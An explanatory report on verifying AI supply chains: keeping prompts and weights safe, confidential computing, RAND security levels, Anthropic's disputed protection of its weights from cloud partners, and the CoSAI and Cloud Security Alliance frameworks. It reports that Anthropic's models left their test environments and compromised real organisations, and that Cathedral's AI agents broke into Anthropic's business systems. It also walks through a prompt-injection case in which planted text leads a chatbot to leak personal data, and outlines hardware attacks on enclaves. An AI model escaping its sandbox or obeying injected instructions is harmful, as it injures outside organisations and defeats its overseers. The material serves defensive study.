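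- Customers could keep their own logs and hand them over when a verifier asks.
- The provider could store prompts for only a short time, perhaps a few days.
- The provider could encrypt the prompts and keep them in a secure building, or in the customer's own country.
- The provider could keep only a small random sample.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model, so cost is not the obstacle.

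The clinic might be willing to keep its own logs, since it already has to store patient records. But the service provider would need to give it the exact prompts, and the inference provider would have to keep the technical settings needed to repeat each request. Asking small customers to confirm their use is simpler but weaker, because a clinic might not notice if a somewhat smaller model had written its notes.

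Random sampling would also reduce the exposure. If a provider kept one prompt in 1,000, it would hold about 10 of a clinic's 10,000 prompts. The verifier would have to choose the sample, because otherwise the provider could keep only the requests it had handled honestly. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the verifier choose from hashes, without seeing the text.

Training data raise the same conflict, because if a developer erases a person's data at her request, a verifier can no longer repeat the part of the training run that used them. Researchers have found ways to prove that a developer removed someone's data from a model, but Balan and colleagues note that the person would have to check every later update to be sure the data had not returned. The proofs also do not show that the developer is serving the updated model.

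### "We do not train on your prompts"

The terms of many consumer AI services allow training on users' data unless the user opts out. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers the terms of six services as of November 2025. Those of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI allowed training by default on users' prompts and the answers they received. Google's terms did not mention training, but an earlier study had found a similar arrangement in its privacy policy. Anthropic's terms also allowed training on conversations that users had rated, even if they had opted out.

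All six services also reserved the right to use the data for purposes other than training models or running the service, such as research and development. A promise not to "train" on prompts may still permit these other uses. The study did not cover business contracts, which often have stricter terms and would be more relevant to the clinic.

A customer can test for some breaches by planting a marker in its data. Balan and colleagues describe vTune, a method for customers who pay a company to adapt a model to their data. The customer hides unusual patterns in the data and later checks whether the model has learned them. A clinic could adapt the idea by including an invented patient with distinctive details in its prompts. If a later model reproduced those details, somebody had probably trained on them. If it did not, the clinic could not rule out training, because the model might have memorised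 the record without repeating it, or the company might have used the record to train a different model.

To show that nobody trained on the prompts, a company would have to account for all the computing that could have used them. Baker and colleagues write that a verifier can confirm a positive claim, such as "we ran the model you paid for", by checking only the declared work. To confirm a negative claim, the verifier must also establish that the company's known data centres did no undeclared work and that it has no hidden ones.

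Small errors in accounting for chip use can hide small violations. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the verifier can account for 99 per cent of them. The remaining 216,000 chip-hours equal 100 chips running for the whole period. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but it could be more than enough to adapt an existing model to a clinic's notes. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and it would work much better at that scale.

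If workload classification showed which chips were only running models, the verifier could concentrate on checking the data used in training runs. This would avoid storing most prompts, but it would fail if the company could disguise training as inference.

New hardware might eventually make the accounts more reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. A group of such chips could prove that nobody had used them to train a model above a certain size. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain. The proof would also not cover chips outside the group, and adapting a model to a few thousand prompts would probably fall below any such limit.

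Evidence is easier to get from employees. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and those who prepare the training data might well notice if it contained customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use, and note that whistleblowers' tips contributed to about $2 billion in fines by the US securities regulator in 2023. An employee's report can expose a violation, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance, especially if only a few loyal staff would have known about a violation.

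### What the clinic could check

Since the model owner never receives the patient's record, the clinic's concerns about retention and training centre on the service provider, the relay and the inference provider. With their cooperation, it could verify:

- that contracts all along the chain prohibit keeping the record or training on it;
- what the model owner has published about its training data, if anything;
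- what an auditor found about logging and deletion on the systems it examined;
- whether a model it can query has learned the details of an invented patient.

It would have to take on trust:

- that the model owner's account of its training data is true and complete;
- that nobody kept a copy of the record outside the systems and dates the audit covered;
- that nobody used the record to train a model the clinic cannot query;
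- that companies joining the chain later will keep to the same terms.

Even if the clinic ran both the application and the model in its own building, it would still depend on the model owner's description of the training data.

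## Can a model and its users' data be kept safe from the owner of the machines?

Confidential computing can hide prompts and weights from nearly all of an infrastructure provider's staff, and from hackers who take over its ordinary software. It does not reliably hide them from someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it, as researchers demonstrated three times in the autumn of 2025. The owner of the machines can always open them, so a customer who distrusts the owner still depends on law, contracts and the harm the owner would suffer if a theft were discovered.

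### From the protected area to the decrypted prompt

Models cannot yet run on encrypted prompts at a useful speed, so confidential computing leaves the data unencrypted during the computation and isolates the part of the machine where the computation runs.

Suppose the clinic's service provider has adapted an open-weight model on its own clinical notes and runs the result on rented machines. It wants to keep the new weights from the infrastructure provider, and the clinic wants to keep its transcripts from that provider too. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the process runs roughly as follows:

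1. The parties agree on a program called a loader, which takes in weights and prompts, runs the model and sends out answers. The loader contains no secrets, so everyone can read its source code and check that it copies nothing.
2. They measure the software. A measurement is a set of hashes of the program, the operating system beneath it and the start-up sequence.
3. The model owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. It gives the key to a key service, with instructions to release it only to a program with the approved measurement.
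4. The infrastructure provider starts the loader in a protected area of the machine, known as an enclave or trusted execution environment. The hardware shuts everything else on the machine, including the main operating system, out of the enclave's memory. It also disables the debugging tools that could watch the program run.
5. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key.
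6. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over, and the enclave decrypts the weights.
7. The application makes the same checks, then encrypts the transcript with the enclave's public key. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted note.

The infrastructure provider carries all these messages but cannot read the secrets in them. A relay between the application and the enclave could likewise forward the transcript without reading it.

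Some services leave out the last step. The application sends the transcript over an ordinary encrypted connection, and the infrastructure provider decrypts it before passing it to the enclave. The weights are still protected, but the provider can read the patient's transcript. A buyer of a "confidential" service should therefore ask whether it protects the weights, the users' data, or both.

Attestation that measures only the loader also does not identify which model is running, because the same loader, with the same measurement, can run many models. To rule out model substitution, the loader would also have to hash the weights it receives and include that hash in the signed statement.

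### Who keeps the key, and who builds the program?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the network, storage and the machine's operating system. Security against such an attacker depends heavily on where the key service runs.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Convenient, and often built to check attestations | The cloud company could get round the release rules |
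| A machine the model owner controls | The cloud company cannot change the rules | Hard to build securely, and the key has to cross an outside network |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

A model owner who distrusts the cloud company can't rely on that company's key service to protect the weights. Using the service also exposes the weights to anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account, because a small change to the key-release rules would let the intruder decrypt them.

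The compiled program may differ from the source code everyone has read. If the model owner compiles it, the clinic cannot rule out that the owner added a function that copies transcripts. If the infrastructure provider compiles it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. Few clinics could do this themselves, but an auditor or an open-source project could do it for them.

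Old versions of the loader are another risk. When the model owner replaces a loader because of a security flaw, the key service must stop accepting the old version's measurement. Otherwise a thief could start the flawed version, pass the attestation check and use the flaw to reach the weights.

The enclave must also include the AI chips, or accelerators, which are separate from the main processor. Nvidia's H100 can form its own enclave and exchange encrypted data with an enclave on the processor. If an accelerator lacks this feature, engineers can reserve it for the enclave alone, but the data then reach it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement "not airtight". Their design also does not address the connections between accelerators, a sizeable omission because the largest models have to be spread over many chips.

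### Who is trusted with what?

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the parties to a confidential AI service, what each is trusted to do, and what each should never obtain. The table condenses that list and uses the role names from the clinic's chain where they fit.

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Define the approved program and protect the weights | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
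| Customer (the clinic) | Decide which data enter the service and what it may log | Readable weights or their keys |
| Infrastructure provider | Keep the machines running and start the program correctly | Readable weights, their keys or the enclave's memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Write it correctly, patch it and enforce the release of keys | The model's keys, unless it also runs the key service |
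| Service provider | Handle prompts, user permissions and logs under the customer's policy | Readable weights or their keys |
| Operator of the key service | Apply the release rules and keep an audit record | Control of the machines, by default |
| User | Send only permitted data | The model's internals or administrative control |

In the clinic's case, the service provider also owns the adapted model, so it fills two of these roles and can read the model's weights.

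This design requires much less trust in the infrastructure provider than an ordinary cloud service does, but more trust in the software supplier and the operator of the key service. NVIDIA warns that the design does not protect against a dishonest key administrator, a malicious program from the model owner, flaws in the code that runs the model, or an application that logs the data it handles. The clinic's service provider could therefore keep every transcript even if the enclave works as intended.

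The infrastructure provider can still switch the machine off, block its network connection or refuse to start the program. It could therefore cut off a customer when a regulator asks, as Heim and colleagues propose. But it would see less of what the customer was doing, which conflicts with proposals that it monitor customers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out machines with such protection, under the names Nitro Enclaves, Confidential Space and Azure Confidential VMs. By the start of 2026, several consumer services also used such designs. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp, and Google with Private AI Compute. In all three, the company offering the service also operates the machines, so the enclave is supposed to protect users from the company itself.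 Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers for outsiders to inspect, and its devices will not send data to a server running anything else.

### The hardware attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the processors that most enclaves run on. The costs in the table are the researchers' own estimates for equipment. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer generations of server memory.

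| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | Protection it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's Confidential Compute |

All three attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system and takes about three minutes, according to a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025). An outsider would find it hard to get both kinds of access, but the owner of the machine already has them.

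Besides exposing an enclave's contents, WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secret keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Anyone who has such a key can sign a false statement that the approved program is running in a genuine enclave. The key service and the clinic's application would find the signature valid and send the weights' key and the transcript to a machine that does not protect them.

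Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks with these products. NVIDIA also says its design does not cover physical attacks or side channels (clues such as timing or power use). This is partly for engineering reasons. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, early enclaves encrypted at most 256 megabytes of memory, little enough for a strong method that encrypts the same data differently each time. Enclaves on today's servers often have to encrypt terabytes, and the strong method would seriously slow them down. Another commenter points out that a processor can hardly protect the whole machine around it. That would take a tamper-resistant casing, like those on the specialised devices companies use to store their most important keys.

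Schneier rejects the exclusion because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He is right about how companies often present the technology, as a way to use a cloud without trusting its owner. NVIDIA is more careful, promising that people with privileged access to the infrastructure should not see the weights "through normal platform control", which does not cover attaching equipment to the memory. The exclusion matters much less to a customer who mainly fears remote hackers or a curious administrator, and for that customer enclaves remain a large improvement on an ordinary rented machine.

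### Do guarded data centres solve the problem?

The usual reply to these attacks is that large data centres have guards, locked halls, cameras and entry records. These measures work well against outsiders and fairly well against a lone employee. A dishonest technician would have to find the right server among thousands, control its operating system and attach the equipment unnoticed, and few technicians have all that access.

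The reply fails if the suspect is the owner, who employs the guards and the people who keep the entry records and decide which server runs which customer's program. A large AI developer might get its own cameras, guards or locked cages if it asked, but a clinic would not. Attestation does not help either, since a signed statement about software does not show who is standing next to the machine. Sealed chips, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would address the problem more directly, if engineers can make the seals work.

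An owner that stole a model or its users' data would still run a considerable risk. It would need the help of several employees, any of whom might report it, and it could face prosecution and lose its other customers. How well these risks deter theft depends on what the owner stands to gain. A clinic's transcripts are worth little to a company with a cloud business to protect, so they are more likely to be exposed by an outside hacker or a careless supplier. The weights of a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars to a company that is building a rival model, as several of the largest infrastructure providers are.

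### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND grade protection by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. The attackers' budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
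| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The equipment for any of the 2025 attacks fits within the SL1 budget, but getting to the server would usually take a much stronger attacker.

RAND recommends SL4 or SL5 for models whose theft would be very dangerous. At these levels it strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, with three conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise. The enclave must be protected against physical attack, the key to the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stay there, and the program must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. For SL5, RAND also recommends that the model owner employ experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the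 weights.

Much of today's confidential computing would fail these conditions. NVIDIA's design does not protect against physical attack, so an operator would have to add its own protection to meet the first condition. The second rules out using the cloud company's key service or one on the model owner's own machine. A developer that wanted SL4 in another company's data centre would therefore need better hardware and a more difficult design than the cloud companies' standard services offer.

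### Must Anthropic protect its weights from its cloud partners?

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer its Claude models to their own customers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments, because senior staff at these partners could take Claude's weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and another commenter from Anthropic's side replied.

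The commitments were in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic harm from its models. The policy's "ASL-3" security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". State-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

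In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic narrowed its promise to cover "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who had "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

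Habryka's argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for those of its partners.
2. Claude is available in many of the partners' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. With the support of a senior executive, a partner's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. Anthropic is unlikely to have its own cameras there, or entry records that the partner cannot alter.
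4. With such access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

He did not think a theft was likely. He guessed there was a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it could not deliver, but he did not call its choice reckless.

Clinton answered that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. The other commenter, whom Habryka calls Holden, wrote that the threat was out of scope because insiders were excluded. These answers are compatible, since a standard can apply in every data centre and still not cover every attacker. Holden added that theft by a partner's executives was unlikely, and that at this level of AI ability he worried mainly about terrorists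 acting alone or in small groups.

The dispute then depended on who counts as an insider. Habryka and most people he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the relevant access. He estimated that including everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines would raise the number to 2,000 to 3,000. Holden preferred to define insiders by authorised access, wherever they work, and expected fewer of them outside Anthropic than inside. He later explained that he meant access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems". On his reading, a data-centre manager without permission to see the weights would not be an insider, so the exclusion would not apply to that manager. Holden guessed that such a person would find it hard to take the weights, but he was not confident.

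The text supports Habryka on this point. The exclusion is a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's published reason for widening it in May 2025 refers to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Another reason Anthropic gave fits Holden's view better. Anthropic meant the standard to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and thought they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than by theft.

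It is much less clear whether a partner could extract the weights. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which gives no employee a way into customers' data, and to the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps in the system that would undermine Amazon's claims. The commenter argued that being near a server does not give someone access to what it holds. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of successful attacks. The three attacks published that autumn support his point for ordinary enclaves. He also took the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a sign that data centres did not yet follow its advice, but this is weaker evidence because a company may publish advice that its partners already follow. Outsiders do not know how the partners protect Claude.

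According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), partners must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including protection against insiders, access logs, prior approval for access, and simulated attacks. Anthropic also considered the threat of attacks on cloud providers. These requirements make theft harder for a partner's employees, but the partner's management runs most of the controls.

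A limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic regards as a more unusual safeguard, is also less effective against the owner of the machines than against a hacker. If, for example, a model had a trillion weights of 8 bits each, or 8 × 10^12 bits in total, and the limit were 10 million bits per second, a thief would need 800,000 seconds, or more than nine days, to copy it. That would give the defenders time to notice. A hacker working over the network would have to get round the limit, but the owner of the data centre could remove a disk. Encryption would then be the only obstacle, and a thief can store encrypted weights for years in the hope of obtaining the key.

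### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the list of attackers, the footnote on insiders or the clause on partners' data centres. Holden had said he would push for clearer wording on insiders, but Anthropic dropped this level of detail, explaining that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for future models.

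Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or replace them with equally strong ones. The 2025 requirements for partners were part of those protections, so they may well continue. But readers of the new policy can no longer tell which attackers the protections must stop. Anthropic now describes its safeguards in regular Risk Reports, though it may remove sensitive details.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the recommendations, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI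 research. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, and it had begun two such projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

The 2025 commitment came close to SL3 on RAND's scale because it covered organised crime, but it fell short on insider threats. The current commitment is to do at least as well, which leaves SL4 as an aspiration.

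The recommendations also bear on the dispute about cloud partners. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. But it says developers who are all subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out machines, so if they joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow its own recommendations without protecting its weights from them.

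## Which frameworks divide responsibility along the chain, and what proof do they ask for?

Anthropic and its cloud partners decide in private contracts who must protect Claude's weights. Two industry groups have published general schemes for dividing such duties. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wants exactly one party to be accountable for each component of an AI system, while the Cloud Security Alliance lists security measures for each kind of company to take. Both schemes are voluntary and let companies supply much of the evidence about themselves.

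### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

In CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), an AI system has five layers:

- **AI Business and Usage:** the rules of the customer's industry, its own policies and the training of its staff.
- **AI Information:** the data that people and programs put in or take out, and who may see them.
- **AI Application:** the product itself and its connections to other software.
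- **AI Platform:** the machines, and the software that runs or adapts models on them.
- **AI Model Provider:** the training of the model and the data that went into it.

CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS, and its governing board approved the framework on May 26, 2026. Employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among those who wrote or reviewed it. The framework supplements official guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, describes what an organisation should do about AI risks, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how to manage AI internally. The CoSAI framework specifies which company should do each task.

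CoSAI's eight roles are the model provider, the data provider, the inference provider (which serves the model), the infrastructure provider (which supplies the platform), the supplier of agent software (which lets a model plan and carry out tasks with other programs), the application developer, the user, and whoever governs AI in the user's organisation. Treating inference and infrastructure as separate roles suits the clinic's chain. The inference provider must make sure nobody has tampered with the model it loads, run it in isolation and check its outputs. The infrastructure provider must keep the machines secure and available, offer encryption and access controls, and tell customers about incidents.

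However, the tables CoSAI uses to assign individual tasks have no column for the company that serves the model. CoSAI's description of the platform provider also includes "model API services", which many inference providers sell. An inference provider and its infrastructure provider could therefore each conclude that the same task is the other's duty.

A customer's responsibility depends on what it buys. A customer that buys a finished application mainly has to govern its staff's use and classify its data, while one that rents bare machines is responsible for nearly everything it runs on them. Most companies in the clinic's chain are both customers and suppliers, so each sale needs its own division of duties. The inference provider rents bare machines, so it is responsible for the safety of the open-weight model it downloaded. It then sells the model's answers as a managed service, and the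 service provider sells the clinic a finished application. The relay in the middle doesn't fit any of the eight roles well.

Accountability also shifts as software acts more independently. CoSAI grades that independence from level 0, where the software only supplies information, to level 5, where people review its decisions afterwards. The user or the user's organisation is accountable for what the software does at levels 0 and 1. The application developer is accountable at levels 2 and 3, where a person approves or supervises the work. CoSAI gives document drafting as an example of level 2, so the developer of the clinic's note-taking application would be accountable for its behaviour and have to build in a step for the doctor's approval.

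### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI's central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. A "responsible" party does the work. The table shows some of the assignments.

| Task | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security | Model provider | None named |
| Adapting the model | Model provider | Application developer |
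| Computing infrastructure | Platform provider | None named |
| Filtering content | Model provider | User's organisation |
| Connections to data and other software | Application developer | User's organisation |
| Identity and access management | User's organisation | Platform provider |

Some of these entries fit closed models better than open-weight ones. If the clinic's service provider adapts an open-weight model on its own notes, the model's original owner can hardly be responsible for the result, because it never learns of the adaptation. The entry makes sense only if the service provider also counts as a model provider.

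CoSAI also makes exceptions to its rule at levels 4 and 5, where the application developer and the supplier of the agent software share accountability for what the software does. Systems at these levels are the most independent, so a dispute over who should have stopped one could be especially serious.

### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI illustrates the rule with a company's chatbot that falls victim to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The instructions get past the chatbot's safeguards, and it reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

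1. The model provider answers for how easily planted instructions can mislead the model, and for documenting known weaknesses.
2. The platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage can spread.
3. The application developer answers for checking inputs, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
4. The company that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding which of them the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

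CoSAI expects that unless responsibility is divided along the chain, the model provider will blame the configuration, the cloud company will blame its customer, and the developer will blame the model. Dividing responsibility lets investigators ask which safeguards failed and requires the owner of each failed safeguard to repair it.

CoSAI's division of responsibility is less useful to a person whose data leaked. Several safeguards probably failed at once, and CoSAI does not say which company should compensate her. A court may hold the company she dealt with liable. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot misstated its bereavement policy.

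Planted instructions can arrive in a user's message or in a document that the application retrieves, so CoSAI names an owner for each kind of text that reaches the model. For example, the customer always owns the user's message, and the model provider always owns the built-in safety instructions. The only entry in the table marked "shared" is for retrieved documents, one of the main routes for the attack, when a customer builds its chatbot on a managed platform.

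CoSAI also makes one party responsible for the hidden instructions in the system prompt. But *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in a supply chain can add its own system prompt, often without the others knowing. It raises the question of whether each should answer only for its own additions or also for how they interact. The service provider cannot reasonably answer for instructions that a relay or an inference provider has secretly added.

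### The Cloud Security Alliance's 247 controls

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a spreadsheet of "control objectives", each describing a security measure or procedure that a company should have. The first version, released in July 2025, had 243 objectives in 18 groups. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. One group, with 13 objectives, covers model security, including the integrity of the model, the protection of its weights and the security of inference.

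The Alliance defines five roles. Four of them, model providers, cloud service providers, application providers and AI customers, correspond fairly closely to the model owner, the infrastructure provider, the service provider and the clinic. The fifth is the "orchestrated service provider", which supplies platforms for connecting and managing models. Inference providers and relays would probably both fall under this fifth role, although they do quite different work.

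The spreadsheet records who owns each control, whom it applies to, which part of the system and stage of the model's life it concerns, and which threats it addresses. A company decides which of its AI systems to cover, selects the controls that apply to its role, puts them in place and assesses the result. It can use a questionnaire for the assessment, which has 320 questions in version 1.1. A buyer can use the same questionnaire to examine a supplier.

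A company can also submit its answers to the Alliance's public STAR registry as a "Level 1" self-assessment. The clinic could look up its service provider there, but the provider would have written the assessment itself. On its page for the matrix, the Alliance described an AI certification as "upcoming".

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) illustrate what an outside audit could add. Some of the checks concern paperwork. For example, one control requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and the auditor checks whether the company keeps a list of the standards that apply to it and whether senior managers oversee the assessment's independence. In more practical checks, auditors test whether customer interfaces enforce authentication, inspect code samples and repair records, interview staff, and confirm that defences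 against malicious prompts are switched on and working.

A company filling in the questionnaire can state that it has these yearly assessments. Its entry in the registry is still a self-assessment.

### What each company must show, and to whom

The table compares the two schemes. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside accountant assesses how well a company's controls worked over a period of months.

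| Scheme and role | Main duty | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI: model provider | Train the model securely, test it and document its weaknesses | Model card, training-data documents, bias tests, results of simulated attacks, list of software components | Can be the company itself |
| CoSAI: company serving the model | Protect the running model and the data it handles | No separate list | Not specified |
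| CoSAI: platform provider | Keep machines secure and available | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of a break-in test, commitments on incidents | An outside accountant, for the SOC 2 report |
| CoSAI: seller of a finished application | Check inputs and control access to data | Whatever applies from the lists for its suppliers | Partly the company itself |
| CoSAI: user's organisation | Set policies and classify data | AI policy, risk register, training records, audit reports | The organisation and its auditors |
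| Alliance: all five roles | Apply the controls relevant to its own services or organisation | Questionnaire answers, and records for an audit | The company itself at Level 1, otherwise a buyer or auditor |

CoSAI counts SOC 2 reports as "attestation", meaning a third party's statement about a company. Hardware attestation is different, and CoSAI's minimum evidence for suppliers does not include it. None of that minimum evidence would show the clinic's service provider that the inference provider ran the model the service provider had ordered. The closest item elsewhere in the framework is a "model registry", the provider's own record of its models. CoSAI keeps more detailed requirements in a separate workbook.

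CoSAI accepts self-assessment most readily from model providers, whose own staff can write everything on its minimum list, including the account of the training data. The Alliance accepts self-assessment from every role for a Level 1 entry. The GovAI Coalition's register of fact sheets is a discouraging precedent, since many vendors disclosed little there about their training data. The Alliance's questions are much more detailed, which should leave less room for vague answers, but companies can still answer them falsely.

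Neither scheme comes with evidence that it reduces incidents. CoSAI predicts that its framework will eliminate finger-pointing and speed up sales, but offers no data from organisations that have used it. It is early to expect any, because CoSAI's timetable allows 30 days for planning, 90 days for implementation and 12 months for reaching "operational maturity", and an organisation that began on the day of publication would still be in the last stage. The Alliance's page on its matrix does not give the number of companies in the registry.

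### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems through software Anthropic had bought from other companies. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, and one of them was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Washington Post article based on a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic said Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

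Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix, according to a Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

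The two companies disagree about the intrusion. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and exaggerated the risk to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and considered the findings significant. He called connections between outside applications and company systems a huge problem for everyone, but according to 凤凰网 he also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

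CoSAI's framework covers this case only by analogy. It starts with an inventory of an organisation's AI systems, which would not include an ordinary sales or personnel program unless it had AI features. If the framework's tables are applied anyway, the software's vendor is responsible for the flaw, and Anthropic is responsible for who and what could access its data. That division seems fair and agrees with Stamos's assessment. It would have settled who had to repair what, though the companies apparently worked that out quickly anyway, but it would not necessarily have kept Cathedral out. Even if a vendor had supplied the SOC 2 report that CoSAI asks for, a periodic audit could easily miss a flaw that AI agents find in half a day.

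The Alliance's matrix fits better because it builds on an older list of controls for general cloud services. Auditors who follow its guidelines for cloud companies examine how widely an access token can be used, how quickly the company repairs flaws and how it warns customers about them. These checks matter when one company's software can read another's files. But a vendor of ordinary business software might never think to use a matrix for AI, so Anthropic itself would have had to ask for the evidence.

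A better test of the single-owner rule comes from July 2026, when The Record reported three cases in which Anthropic's models had left their test environments and compromised real organisations. Anthropic said the cases happened because a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped evaluate the models, had left the machines running Claude open to the internet. Isolating test machines is a single, well-defined task, and a written agreement making one of the two companies accountable for it might well have led somebody to check the connection.

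### Does a single owner keep responsibility from getting lost?

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, begin with the older problem of "many hands", where many people contribute to a result and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. They argue that supply chains make this harder because each company keeps control of its own service and may know little about companies even one or two steps away. Typically, nobody controls the whole chain, and the companies in it can change from one use to the next, as when a relay picks a new inference provider.

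*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to make one company responsible for an entire outcome that several produced. CoSAI's single-owner rule answers part of this criticism, because it asks for one owner per component and does not require anyone to control the whole chain. The rule helps much less when every component works roughly as its owner intended and the harm comes from their combination.

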